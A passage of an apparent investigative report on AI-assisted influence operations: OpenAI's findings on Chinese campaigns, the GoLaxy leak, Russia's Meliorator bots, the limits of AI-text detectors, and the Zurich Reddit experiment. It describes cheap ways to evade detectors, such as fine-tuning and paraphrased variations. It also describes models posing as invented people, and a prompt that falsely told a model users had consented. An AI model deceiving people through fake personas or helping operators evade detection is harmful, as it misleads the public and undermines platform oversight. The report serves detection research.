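ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia. In it, the operators claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support and to have launched a set of hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

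OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October onwards. It accompanied memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm that American tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. None of these posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The hashtag's wording was rare and not quite idiomatic Japanese, so a coincidence is unlikely. Many of the accounts dated from late October, and the memes covered two of the topics in the report. The user had outlined those topics before the posts appeared, which suggests that they were not describing somebody else's campaign. In November, accounts began to post the same memes under a more natural version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel posted copies of the same video under both versions, so the operators had probably corrected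 their own wording.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, no copy of the video had more than four views, most of the tweets had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. If that is true, the platforms recognised much of the network without seeing any prompts. The user is the only source for this figure. Operators have little reason to invent a failure, but they might use lost accounts to excuse poor results.

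### Older attacks in the same user's reports

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". The reports covered much more than Takaichi. One prompt described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. The shared phrase connects the user's reports to a network that researchers already knew, but it doesn't prove that the user worked on the site.

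Another connection is an X account that posted five tweets with the original hashtag against Takaichi on 19 November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, who had quoted the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports described attacks on both Li and the group.

Some of the user's claims concerned events that had left public traces years earlier. According to the user, operators had announced the death of Jie Lijian, a living dissident, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such rumours in October 2023, and OpenAI found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary in August 2023. OpenAI doesn't attribute the account to a particular operation, and somebody who had only read the news report could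 have told the same story.

A claim about Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, is harder to explain that way. The user wrote that operators had opened accounts there in the names of leading dissidents, to register before the real people did. OpenAI's investigators searched Bluesky and found five accounts that imitated Hui Bo, another of the user's targets, all created on 5 December 2024.

People outside the operation can't easily check the rest of what the user wrote. The user described operators who posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. The user also quoted a security official who said that colleagues had forged papers from a US county court to get an account removed, but never completed the attempt.

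One report also gave a figure of 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, partly using open-weight models. Like other operators' figures, these may be inflated. Another update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. This low engagement figure is more believable than the staffing figures because it makes the unit look bad.

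According to some reports, dissidents had lost followers or given up because of the harassment. OpenAI takes these claims seriously, given the physical and psychological pressure the user described, but it could not confirm all of them. Li and Hui still had active accounts at the end of November, although X had restricted Hui's.

### Performance reviews, work reports and sales pitches

Other operators had already made the same mistake. In June 2025, OpenAI reported on a network it calls Sneer Review, which posted comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, mainly on TikTok and X. OpenAI first detected the users because they were generating social media posts in bulk. During the investigation, it found that they were also drafting internal performance reviews, which confirmed its suspicions.

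One review described in detail how the team had set up and run the operation, including timelines, the platforms to target and maintenance tasks, starting with logging into each account and checking that it was active. The network's public behaviour closely matched these procedures. This is evidence that the team ran the network, because someone who only shared its opinions would not have had its maintenance schedule.

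If the operators used comment counts to measure success in a review, they would mostly have been counting the network's own comments. The users generated 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the video displayed 199.

The documents are less clear about who employed the team. One user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. The users also generated an essay on how members of the security organisations should cultivate self-discipline, in the style of an official public security document. Propaganda and public security are separate parts of the Chinese state, so the two clues suggest different employers.

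The users behind the data centre campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026 also used ChatGPT to write and edit work reports. OpenAI judges that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One report, about Facebook, recommended personas with believable daily lives, a mix of ordinary posts and paid advertisements, and backup accounts. It also advised keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect coordination.

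This advice is useful evidence of what exposes networks, because it shows which signals worried the operators. They expected Facebook to connect the accounts by their behaviour, as Meta says it does. But a work report can describe plans as well as results. The posts OpenAI reproduces from this campaign are from X, so the report doesn't establish that the team built the Facebook network it described.

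Investigators can check sales pitches in the same way. Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, is connected to an operation that OpenAI calls High Five. In its pitches, the operation said it had created five TikTok channels to promote President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Investigators found all five, along with dozens of accounts that posted comments written by ChatGPT under the videos. The channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each.

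Another operation in the same OpenAI report, VAGue Focus, probably came from China. Its users described their supposed news outlet and consultancy as fronts for collecting intelligence. In what resembled marketing material, they claimed to run fake campaigns, recruit sources and use machine learning to find influential people on social media. OpenAI saw activity of this kind but could identify only nine X accounts and one website. The claims described the work roughly accurately but exaggerated its scale.

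### The GoLaxy files

In all these cases, the public has only OpenAI's summaries of the documents. In April 2025, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages in Chinese from GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing. He pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then asked Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to help. Goldstein and Benson have since made the files themselves available in *The GoLaxy Documents* to anyone who wants to examine them.

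The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the leak appears to have come from an employee unhappy with the company's pay and working conditions. Such an employee would have had a motive to embarrass the company, but also access to real files.

The evidence about GoLaxy's clients is fairly strong. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. A client list in the files includes China's internet regulator, its Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The New York Times also names the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, as a client. Former American officials told the newspaper that US intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's work with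 the security agencies.

GoLaxy called the Times's information "misinformation" and denied any connection to a government body. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Even so, Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write only that GoLaxy "claims" to have worked for intelligence and military institutions.

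It is much less certain what GoLaxy did for these clients, because the files mix past work with proposals. GoLaxy advertised its main product, the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, as a way to monitor opinion, choose targets, write content and post it through hundreds of fake accounts.

| Work described in the files | Used or only planned |
|---|---|
| Fake Facebook accounts that spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies | Used, by the company's account |
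| Messages playing down opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law | Used, by the company's account |
| Messages to exploit divisions before Taiwan's 2024 election | Recommended in December 2023, with no clear evidence that anyone posted them |
| At least 100 virtual personas able to interact in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English | Planned |
| Automatic writing and posting of propaganda through GoPro | Advertised, but the files don't establish that GoLaxy used it |

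Goldstein and Benson made a stronger claim in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), calling AI-driven propaganda "operational" and "sophisticated". The New York Times' more cautious reading fits the files better. Most of the pages have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The campaigns GoLaxy described as finished include work from before ChatGPT's release, and the newspaper's evidence that the company uses DeepSeek's model comes from GoLaxy's website, not from the leak. The files are good evidence that a company with state clients ran fake accounts and wanted to automate them, but weaker evidence that a language model wrote for those accounts.

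Doublethink Lab came closest to connecting the files to live personas. According to The Online Citizen, the lab's researchers identified four social media accounts that they believe GoLaxy operated. GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the files, had followed or befriended two of them. These connections were publicly visible, but nobody could tell they were significant until the leak named the engineers. One of the four accounts was still active when Doublethink Lab published its findings.

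The gap between four accounts and hundreds could mean that GoLaxy hid the others well or that it never had them. In its pitch, apparently prepared for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the company acknowledged that it struggled to build many convincing accounts without alerting the platforms. GoLaxy is unlikely to have invented that problem when it was trying to impress its audience.

Even basic figures from the files need checking. The New York Times reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, while The Online Citizen describes data on every member of the 117th Congress, more than 500 people. The files may contain both, or one outlet may have misread them. The files are public, so an outsider can check.

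### Meliorator's "souls" and "thoughts"

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. The sworn affidavits that the FBI filed to get the warrants describe Meliorator, software that people at RT, a Russian state broadcaster, began developing in 2022. It created fictitious people and ran their accounts.

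An unnamed US government agency gave the FBI its first lead by telling it about two RT employees, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. The FBI then obtained from X the email addresses behind suspect accounts. Many of the addresses used unfamiliar domains, which a provider in Arizona had sold to a customer who used a false name. A Google account associated with the domains listed a second account's email address for recovery, and the second account listed a third. The third account, opened in 2015, had the telephone number of one of the two RT employees.

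This trail of records from several American companies supports the part of the tip about RT. The affidavits also allege that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, created an organisation with Kremlin approval and money, and that its members had access to the bot farm. According to Talking Points Memo, that information came from the unnamed agency, so the public has less evidence for it. The affidavits also present only one side's case, since the people they accuse can't respond before a judge grants a warrant.

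Investigators also had the developers' own files. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with American, Canadian and Dutch partners, analyses Meliorator's code without explaining how the agencies obtained it. The program's control panel had a tab called "souls" for the false identities and one called "thoughts" for actions such as liking, sharing and commenting.

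The operators could create three kinds of persona. The first had full profiles and did most of the posting, the second had almost empty profiles and mainly liked other posts, and the third, the most realistic, gathered followers and repeated other accounts' disinformation. A network with such different roles would look less uniform than fox8.

The case leaves little doubt that RT's affiliates used Meliorator on X. The Justice Department published examples from October and November 2023, including posts by an invented Minneapolis resident named "Ricardo Abbott". As of June 2024 the software worked only on X. Its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram, but these are evidence only of a plan to use it there.

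The figure of 968 accounts comes from the FBI's investigation, so it is more reliable than the claims about fake accounts in GoLaxy's sales pitch. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of their influence. One of the bots whose posts the FBI cited had 23 followers, and the affidavit gave no audience figures for the others. X had found and suspended many of the bots before the government acted.

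It is also unclear how much a language model contributed. The FBI says that the operators used AI to make profile photographs and that Meliorator could formulate messages to suit each type of persona, but it doesn't name a language model. The Justice Department mentions text generation only when it explains what bot farms can include. Its four examples from X are all videos, three of them of Vladimir Putin speaking, and an operator could have posted all four without a language model.

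## Text detection: whether the writing itself shows that a model wrote it

The FBI's description of Meliorator does not specify how many of the bots' posts a language model wrote. With a reliable text detector, anyone who had saved the posts could find out without a warrant or a leaked file. Marge Pelletier's neighbours could check her comment the same way.

### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next and usually picks a likely one, so its writing tends to be more predictable than a person's. The detector runs the text through a language model and records how probable each word was. Investigators seldom have the model the operator used, so they need to use a different one.

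A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model had to choose from at each step. In a short post, a single word can change the perplexity enough to make the text look human or artificial. If every word in a ten-word comment had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Replacing one word with a local street name that had a probability of one in 10,000 would raise it to about 8.7. In a 300-word article that also started at 4, the same replacement would raise it only to about 4.1.

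Other detectors are classifiers, language models trained on texts labelled "human" or "AI" until they can sort new ones. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes one trained on pairs of human and model-written texts about the same topic. A classifier can pick up habits that nobody has listed, but it may fail on text from newer models or on kinds of writing missing from its training data. Pangram, a commercial detector, divides long texts into segments and scores each one before reaching an overall verdict, but a tweet is too short to divide this way.

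*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* cites a theoretical argument that detectors can work as long as human and model-written text differ at all, but need larger samples as models improve. If the people running the Marge persona switch to a better model, investigators can't make her comment longer, but they can collect more of her comments.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI developer adds to text as the model writes it. In one design, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the green words slightly more likely. The division changes at every word, so readers don't notice the pattern. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

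Ordinary text has about as many green words as red ones. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 70%. Marge's 30-word comment would then have about 21 green words instead of 15. About one unmarked comment in 47 would have 21 or more by chance, so among 1,000 comments by real residents, roughly 21 would look as suspicious as hers. Ten of her comments together would have about 210 green words out of 300, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 100 billion.

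A watermark can survive light editing that would prevent an exact match, because most of the green words stay in place. Heavier paraphrasing weakens it considerably. The method also works only if the developer added a watermark, and Yang and Menczer could not tell whether OpenAI had. With an open-weight model, the operator can remove it. None of the investigators in the cases described so far mention using a watermark.

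### The tests on fox8 in 2023

After identifying fox8, Yang and Menczer tested whether existing tools would have recognised the bots without the leaked refusals. They began with Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and contacts. With a cut-off of 2.5, it recognised almost none of the bots. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT's release.

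GPTZero, a commercial text detector, required at least 250 characters at the time, so Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one document. They also looked at its scores for individual sentences. All the probabilities were close to zero, even for the leaked refusals.

OpenAI's classifier did somewhat better. Its website required at least 1,000 characters, and most of the joined tweets scored near zero there too, possibly because the operator had generated them in separate sessions. Yang and Menczer then bypassed this minimum and submitted the tweets one by one. The leaked refusals typically scored very high, while the other tweets' scores ranged from 0 to 100.

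They therefore averaged the scores of each account's tweets. For comparison, they used 1,140 human accounts whose tweets other researchers had collected years before ChatGPT was released. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. The best cut-off was 52.7, which gave an F1 score of 0.84.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. The formula is

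F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. On a set that is half bots, a program that flagged every account would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds. Yang and Menczer also chose the cut-off that maximised F1 on the same accounts they used to measure it, which inflates the score.

The humans' scores varied more than the bots', with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6. If each set of scores follows a bell curve, the cut-off catches about 97% of the bots and wrongly flags about a third of the humans. Those rates are estimates, but they produce an F1 of 0.84.

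The results of a field test were consistent with this error rate. Yang and Menczer sampled accounts that had tweeted between 8 and 14 May 2023 and found 1,986 with at least one usable tweet in English. The method flagged 815 of them, or 41%. The researchers then checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, looking at profiles, followers and possible coordination. Only a few seemed suspicious, and the researchers could not say for certain that a model had written any of those accounts' tweets.

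A hand check can miss a convincing fake, so a few more of the 250 may have been bots. But many of the false alarms clearly occurred because the accounts had only one or two very short tweets. The classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60.

OpenAI released the classifier on 31 January 2023 and warned that it was "very unreliable" on texts below 1,000 characters, more than three times the length of an ordinary tweet. In OpenAI's test on difficult English texts, it caught 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by humans. The company had withdrawn it by 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

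### When bots are rare

A detector can do well on a balanced test and still be wrong nearly every time it flags an account on a real platform. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of real people. In a test with 1,140 of each, it would flag 1,026 bots and 57 humans, giving it a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92.

Now suppose someone runs it on 100,000 accounts, of which one in 1,000 is a bot.

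| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 100 | 90 |
| Real people | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 2%, and the F1 falls to 0.03. The detector is as good as before, but there are far more real people it can wrongly flag. For half its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one real person in 1,100.

Nobody knows the true share of such bots, but Yang and Menczer believed they were still rare on Twitter in 2023. If the share were one in 1,000, for example, about one in 350 alarms from their averaging method would have been correct.

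### How much detectors have improved

Judging today's detectors fairly requires more recent results than those of 2023. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested several detectors on posts much like those a persona network might publish. The three researchers, from the National Research Council Canada, collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the topic and opinion of each tweet, then asked various models to write a new tweet from the summary in a casual style.

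GPTZero distinguished GPT-4o's tweets from human tweets with 94.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o mini's with 97.1%. The researchers also trained a classifier on tweets from the same model it would be tested on, and it was 99.9% accurate for GPT-4o.

Newer tests also favour the commercial detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 400 texts in a set of 200 by humans and 200 by recent models. The model texts included Reddit posts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares seven detectors. Pangram had the highest overall score, 0.982, ahead of GPTZero with 0.909. That comparison was not specific to social media.

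Two hundred human texts are too few to establish that false alarms are that rare. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still flag none of the 200 about 13% of the time. At that error rate, with one bot in 1,000 accounts, only about 9% of the accounts it flagged would be bots, even if it caught every bot. A detector with much rarer false alarms would be far more useful for finding bots.

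The error rate also depends on which results count as a detection. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "mixed" instead of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors very rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

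Pangram and GPTZero sometimes disagree, even on longer texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of them, and in 108 of those cases it labelled an article human that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. At least one detector was wrong about each of the 118 articles, but it isn't known which.

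### Cheap ways to avoid detection

Dawkins and colleagues also tried two methods that an operator could easily use. They gave the model a real tweet and asked for ten variations. They also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further, on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets from 2019. Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours and cost between three cents and $26.

The table gives accuracy on sets that were half human and half AI, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama 3 8B is an open-weight model from Meta.

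| Source of the AI tweets | GPTZero on GPT-4o | GPTZero on Llama 3 8B | Specially trained classifier on GPT-4o | Specially trained classifier on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, from a topic and opinion | 94.5% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary model, ten variations on a real tweet | 62.3% | 75.1% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on 800 tweets | 50.1% | 51.7% | 72.3% | 83.7% |
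| Model fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 49.4% | 49.9% | 71.6% | 80.3% |

GPTZero did no better than guessing on tweets from fine-tuned models. Specially trained classifiers still had some success, but their training data came from the same model whose tweets they had to detect, and an investigator would rarely have such data. When Dawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets from ordinary models instead, accuracy on tweets from the fine-tuned models was at most about 56%.

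Fine-tuning removed most of the visible differences between GPT-4o's tweets and human ones. A random tweet from the ordinary model had more emojis than a random human tweet at least 92% of the time. The ordinary model's tweets were also usually longer and had fewer mentions of other users. After fine-tuning, the differences in emojis and length almost disappeared. Readers also found the tweets harder to recognise as a model's. In a study, 250 participants recruited online were right about 61% of the time with ordinary GPT-4o tweets and 54% with fine-tuned ones.

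The variations on a real tweet are arguably the more worrying result, because producing them takes no technical skill. Operators have long copied other people's posts, and an operator who pastes those posts into a prompt may unintentionally make the output harder to detect.

These results date from 2025, and GPTZero may have improved since. Dawkins and colleagues tested only English posts written in the style of X, and they suggest that detectors might do better on platforms with longer posts, such as Reddit. But their posts weren't written to evade detection, and detectors can do worse on text that is. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers put AI-written versions of academic abstracts through another round of rewriting to make them seem human. The detectors then caught fewer than 4%, even though an abstract is several times as long as a tweet.

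### Real people who use ChatGPT

A detector can also correctly flag text as AI-written when the person who posted it is genuine. Dawkins and colleagues point out that people who aren't fluent in a language use AI to write clear messages in it.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports how often two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts. After a model had lightly edited abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

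Suppose that 10% of real users have a model help with their posts, and that one account in 1,000 is a fake persona run with a model. Out of 100,000 accounts, a detector that identified model-written text without error would flag all 100 personas and 9,990 real people, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be fake. This share will fall further as more people use AI for everyday writing, however good the detectors become.

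Detectors may also be unfair to some groups, as Dawkins and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms can be more common for people with different language skills. An investigator looking for foreign operators who pose as locals might therefore wrongly accuse immigrants who do live in the country.

### TRACE-Bot

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines text detection with other evidence about an account. The program scores the account's tweets with two text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. It also uses the profile, including the name, biography, creation date and follower count, and the order in which the account posts, reposts and replies. It writes that order as a string of letters and compresses it, because a repetitive routine compresses better than a varied one.

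Wang and colleagues trained the program on part of each of two datasets, fox8 and BotSim-24, and tested it on accounts left out of the training. BotSim-24 has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 simulated bots. The program correctly classified 98.46% of the fox8 accounts and 97.50% of the BotSim-24 accounts, more than any of the 11 existing methods they compared it with.

They also removed parts of the data to find out what each contributed.

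| Data the program used | F1 on fox8 | F1 on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Profile and activity, without tweets | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Profile only | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Tweets only | 0.835 | 0.795 |
| Activity only | 0.874 | 0.447 |

The tweets hardly helped the program. Including them made a difference of about two accounts out of 456 on fox8, and the program did slightly better without them on BotSim-24. The profile alone worked as well as all three kinds of data together on fox8, and better on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues attribute the program's strength to combining all three, but their figures are better evidence that account data works than that text detection does.

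Even the success with profiles may not carry over to other networks. All the fox8 bots belonged to one network, and many mentioned cryptocurrency when describing themselves. Because Wang and colleagues divided the accounts at random, the program had trained on hundreds of fox8 bots before it was tested on the rest. Finding more members of a known network is useful, but easier than recognising a new one. Researchers had also collected the human accounts' data years before the bots' data, so the program may have learnt to distinguish older data from newer.

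Wang and colleagues report no trial on a live platform, and they acknowledge that they tested only English-language accounts on Twitter. Their figures for the fox8 test imply that the program wrongly flagged four of 228 humans. If it wrongly flagged humans at that rate on a platform where one account in 1,000 was a bot, about 5% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

### Missing dashes

Many readers look for simpler clues, and the best known is the em dash. But in October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network that either asked the model to leave em dashes out or apparently deleted them before publication.

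The user behind No Bell, the operation that planted articles by the fictitious Dr Manuel Godsin in African media, sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes and write like a human journalist. OpenAI found that a news website in Ghana had published one of the user's articles without the dashes in ChatGPT's version. Whoever removed them put nothing in their place, which garbled one sentence after the word "ceasefire". In the campaign to defend the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, ChatGPT's dashes were also removed from at least one article before publication.

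OpenAI could recognise the deletions because it had the original text. A reader in Ghana would have seen only a badly edited sentence, and human journalists write many of those too. The missing dashes are good evidence that somebody wanted to hide AI use, but only for an investigator who already knows a model wrote the article.

Some operators don't remove the em dashes that language models tend to use. OpenAI named a Chinese operation "Nine-emdash Line" partly because of the dashes in its posts, most of which appeared on X. The name is a pun on the nine-dash line, which marks China's claims in the South China Sea. Dashes alone are weak evidence, since many people used them long before ChatGPT. Honest writers can also start avoiding them for fear of being mistaken for a machine. Neither the presence nor the absence of dashes reliably shows whether a model wrote the text.

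### Detectors as a first lead

None of the networks described so far is known to have been discovered through a text detector. OpenAI's June 2026 report doesn't mention a detector. The closest case is NewsGuard's discovery of 171 fake accounts in Ghana, but the researchers used a detector only after they became suspicious. A detector may still have provided the first lead in a case where investigators didn't publish it.

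NewsGuard's order of work makes sense because a detector is much more useful on a group of accounts that already look connected. An investigator could check the forty accounts that oppose Marge's port with the detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of real people. It would flag about two if the accounts belonged to unconnected residents who wrote their own comments, and about 36 if a model wrote for all of them. With 36 flagged, the investigator still could not be sure about Marge in particular but would have strong evidence that the group was fake, unless the forty were real members of a residents' association that had asked ChatGPT to polish everyone's comments.

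## The r/changemyview experiment: AI personas whose readers raised no alarm

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. They posted about 1,780 comments, many under invented identities. These personas hardly ever appeared in the same discussion, so an investigator had less to compare than with Marge and her thirty-nine fellow residents, who all comment on the same port. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, telling the forum's moderators only after they had collected their data.

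The researchers wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside a laboratory. Whether anyone would notice the models was a side question, and the evidence on it is weaker than the researchers suggest.

### What a delta measures

People post an opinion on r/changemyview and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster responds with a delta, the Greek letter ∆, which members collect as a mark of honour. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* in The Washington Post.

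Deltas gave the researchers a public record of who had persuaded whom. But posters award deltas during the conversation, so the record can't show whether a new opinion lasted until the next day.

### From a post to a reply

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft that never went through peer review. They first had a model reject any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

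- Generic: the models received only the post's title and text.
- Personalisation: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community Aligned: a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply, after fine-tuning on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one remained. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never more than three hours. The researchers say one of them read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

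These precautions removed some of the clues that had exposed other networks. Anyone who read each comment before it was posted would have noticed a refusal like the ones fox8 posted. The researchers also divided the work in the first two conditions among GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, so no AI developer's records covered all of it. No published account of the experiment reports that a developer noticed anything.

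404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the prompt for guessing posters' traits, in which the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented, but an employee of a developer who happened to read the prompts might have been reassured by them.

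### People who existed for one comment

The prompts also let the models invent people. Willison (2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*) quoted one that prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences. One persona had a Hispanic wife with parents from El Salvador, and used her family's views to make a point about immigration. The CMV Mod Team (2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*) listed accounts posing as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder found one posing as a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others posing as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

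Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, posted by 33 accounts. In 43% of them, the writer claimed an identity or a personal experience. A language model classified the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions.

That is about 20 such claims per account. Marge has to remain the same retired bus driver from week to week because her neighbours on the local page will remember what she said. The accounts on r/changemyview didn't have this problem, because their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and an account almost always left only one comment in each. The draft also doesn't describe any step that gave the model an account's earlier claims about itself. A reader might therefore have found contradictions in an account's life story by opening its history, but not by reading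 a single comment.

The archive may make the exchanges look shorter than they were. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, about 250 more than Jaidka and Ahmed had, and some of the missing comments could be follow-up replies. Even if they all were, most of the accounts' conversations would still have ended after one comment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a model can keep up a false identity under questioning, as a romance scammer's persona has to.

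### Three to six times the human rate

The draft reports that the AI comments won deltas between three and six times as often as human ones.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models, Personalisation | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models, Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model, Community Aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers also compared the models with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments did better than 99% of these members.

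Personalisation made little or no difference. The 478 posts were spread across three conditions, about 160 in each, so the gap between Personalisation and Generic was roughly two deltas. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their comments drew some of the strongest objections to the experiment, and the draft contains no good evidence that it made the replies more persuasive.

The human figure includes every direct reply, even careless ones, while the models' figure includes only replies that another model judged the best of 16 attempts. The accounts also replied soon after a post appeared, when its author was more likely to be reading, though the researchers say their results were similar after they adjusted for this.

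A more serious problem is that the researchers discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on by the time of the draft, because somebody later deleted them. The researchers don't say in the draft whether they treated the human comparison the same way. The Decoder's totals, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, work out at 7.7%, a little under three times the human rate. That isn't a fair comparison either, since it may count follow-up replies and comments that Reddit had hidden from everyone. But it suggests that the headline figure depends a good deal on which comments one counts.

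Willison objects to the invented people. Honest members can use only their own experiences, while the models could invent a counsellor or a veteran whenever one would help. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of lying about oneself, which a human liar would also have. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) raised the further problem that some of the supposedly human comments may have been written with AI.

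None of this makes it likely that the models were unpersuasive. The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so readers on the whole approved of their comments. Exactly how many times more persuasive the models were than human commenters is much less certain, and nobody is likely to review that figure now, because the researchers agreed not to publish.

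### How the forum found out

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They described the message as a disclosure step that the university had approved, and supplied the draft and a list of their accounts. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

The researchers hoped to be the ones to explain the experiment to the forum's members. A moderator told The Atlantic that they seemed "rather surprised" by the negative response. The moderators asked the researchers to apologise to the forum's users and not to publish, but the researchers refused. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and then announced the experiment to the forum on 26 April.

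The operators provided the first lead by confessing, and they also supplied the list that confirmed which accounts belonged together. No user, moderator or text detector is known to have exposed the accounts. The accounts were attributed only to the university, because the moderators agreed not to name the researchers.

### What the silence is worth

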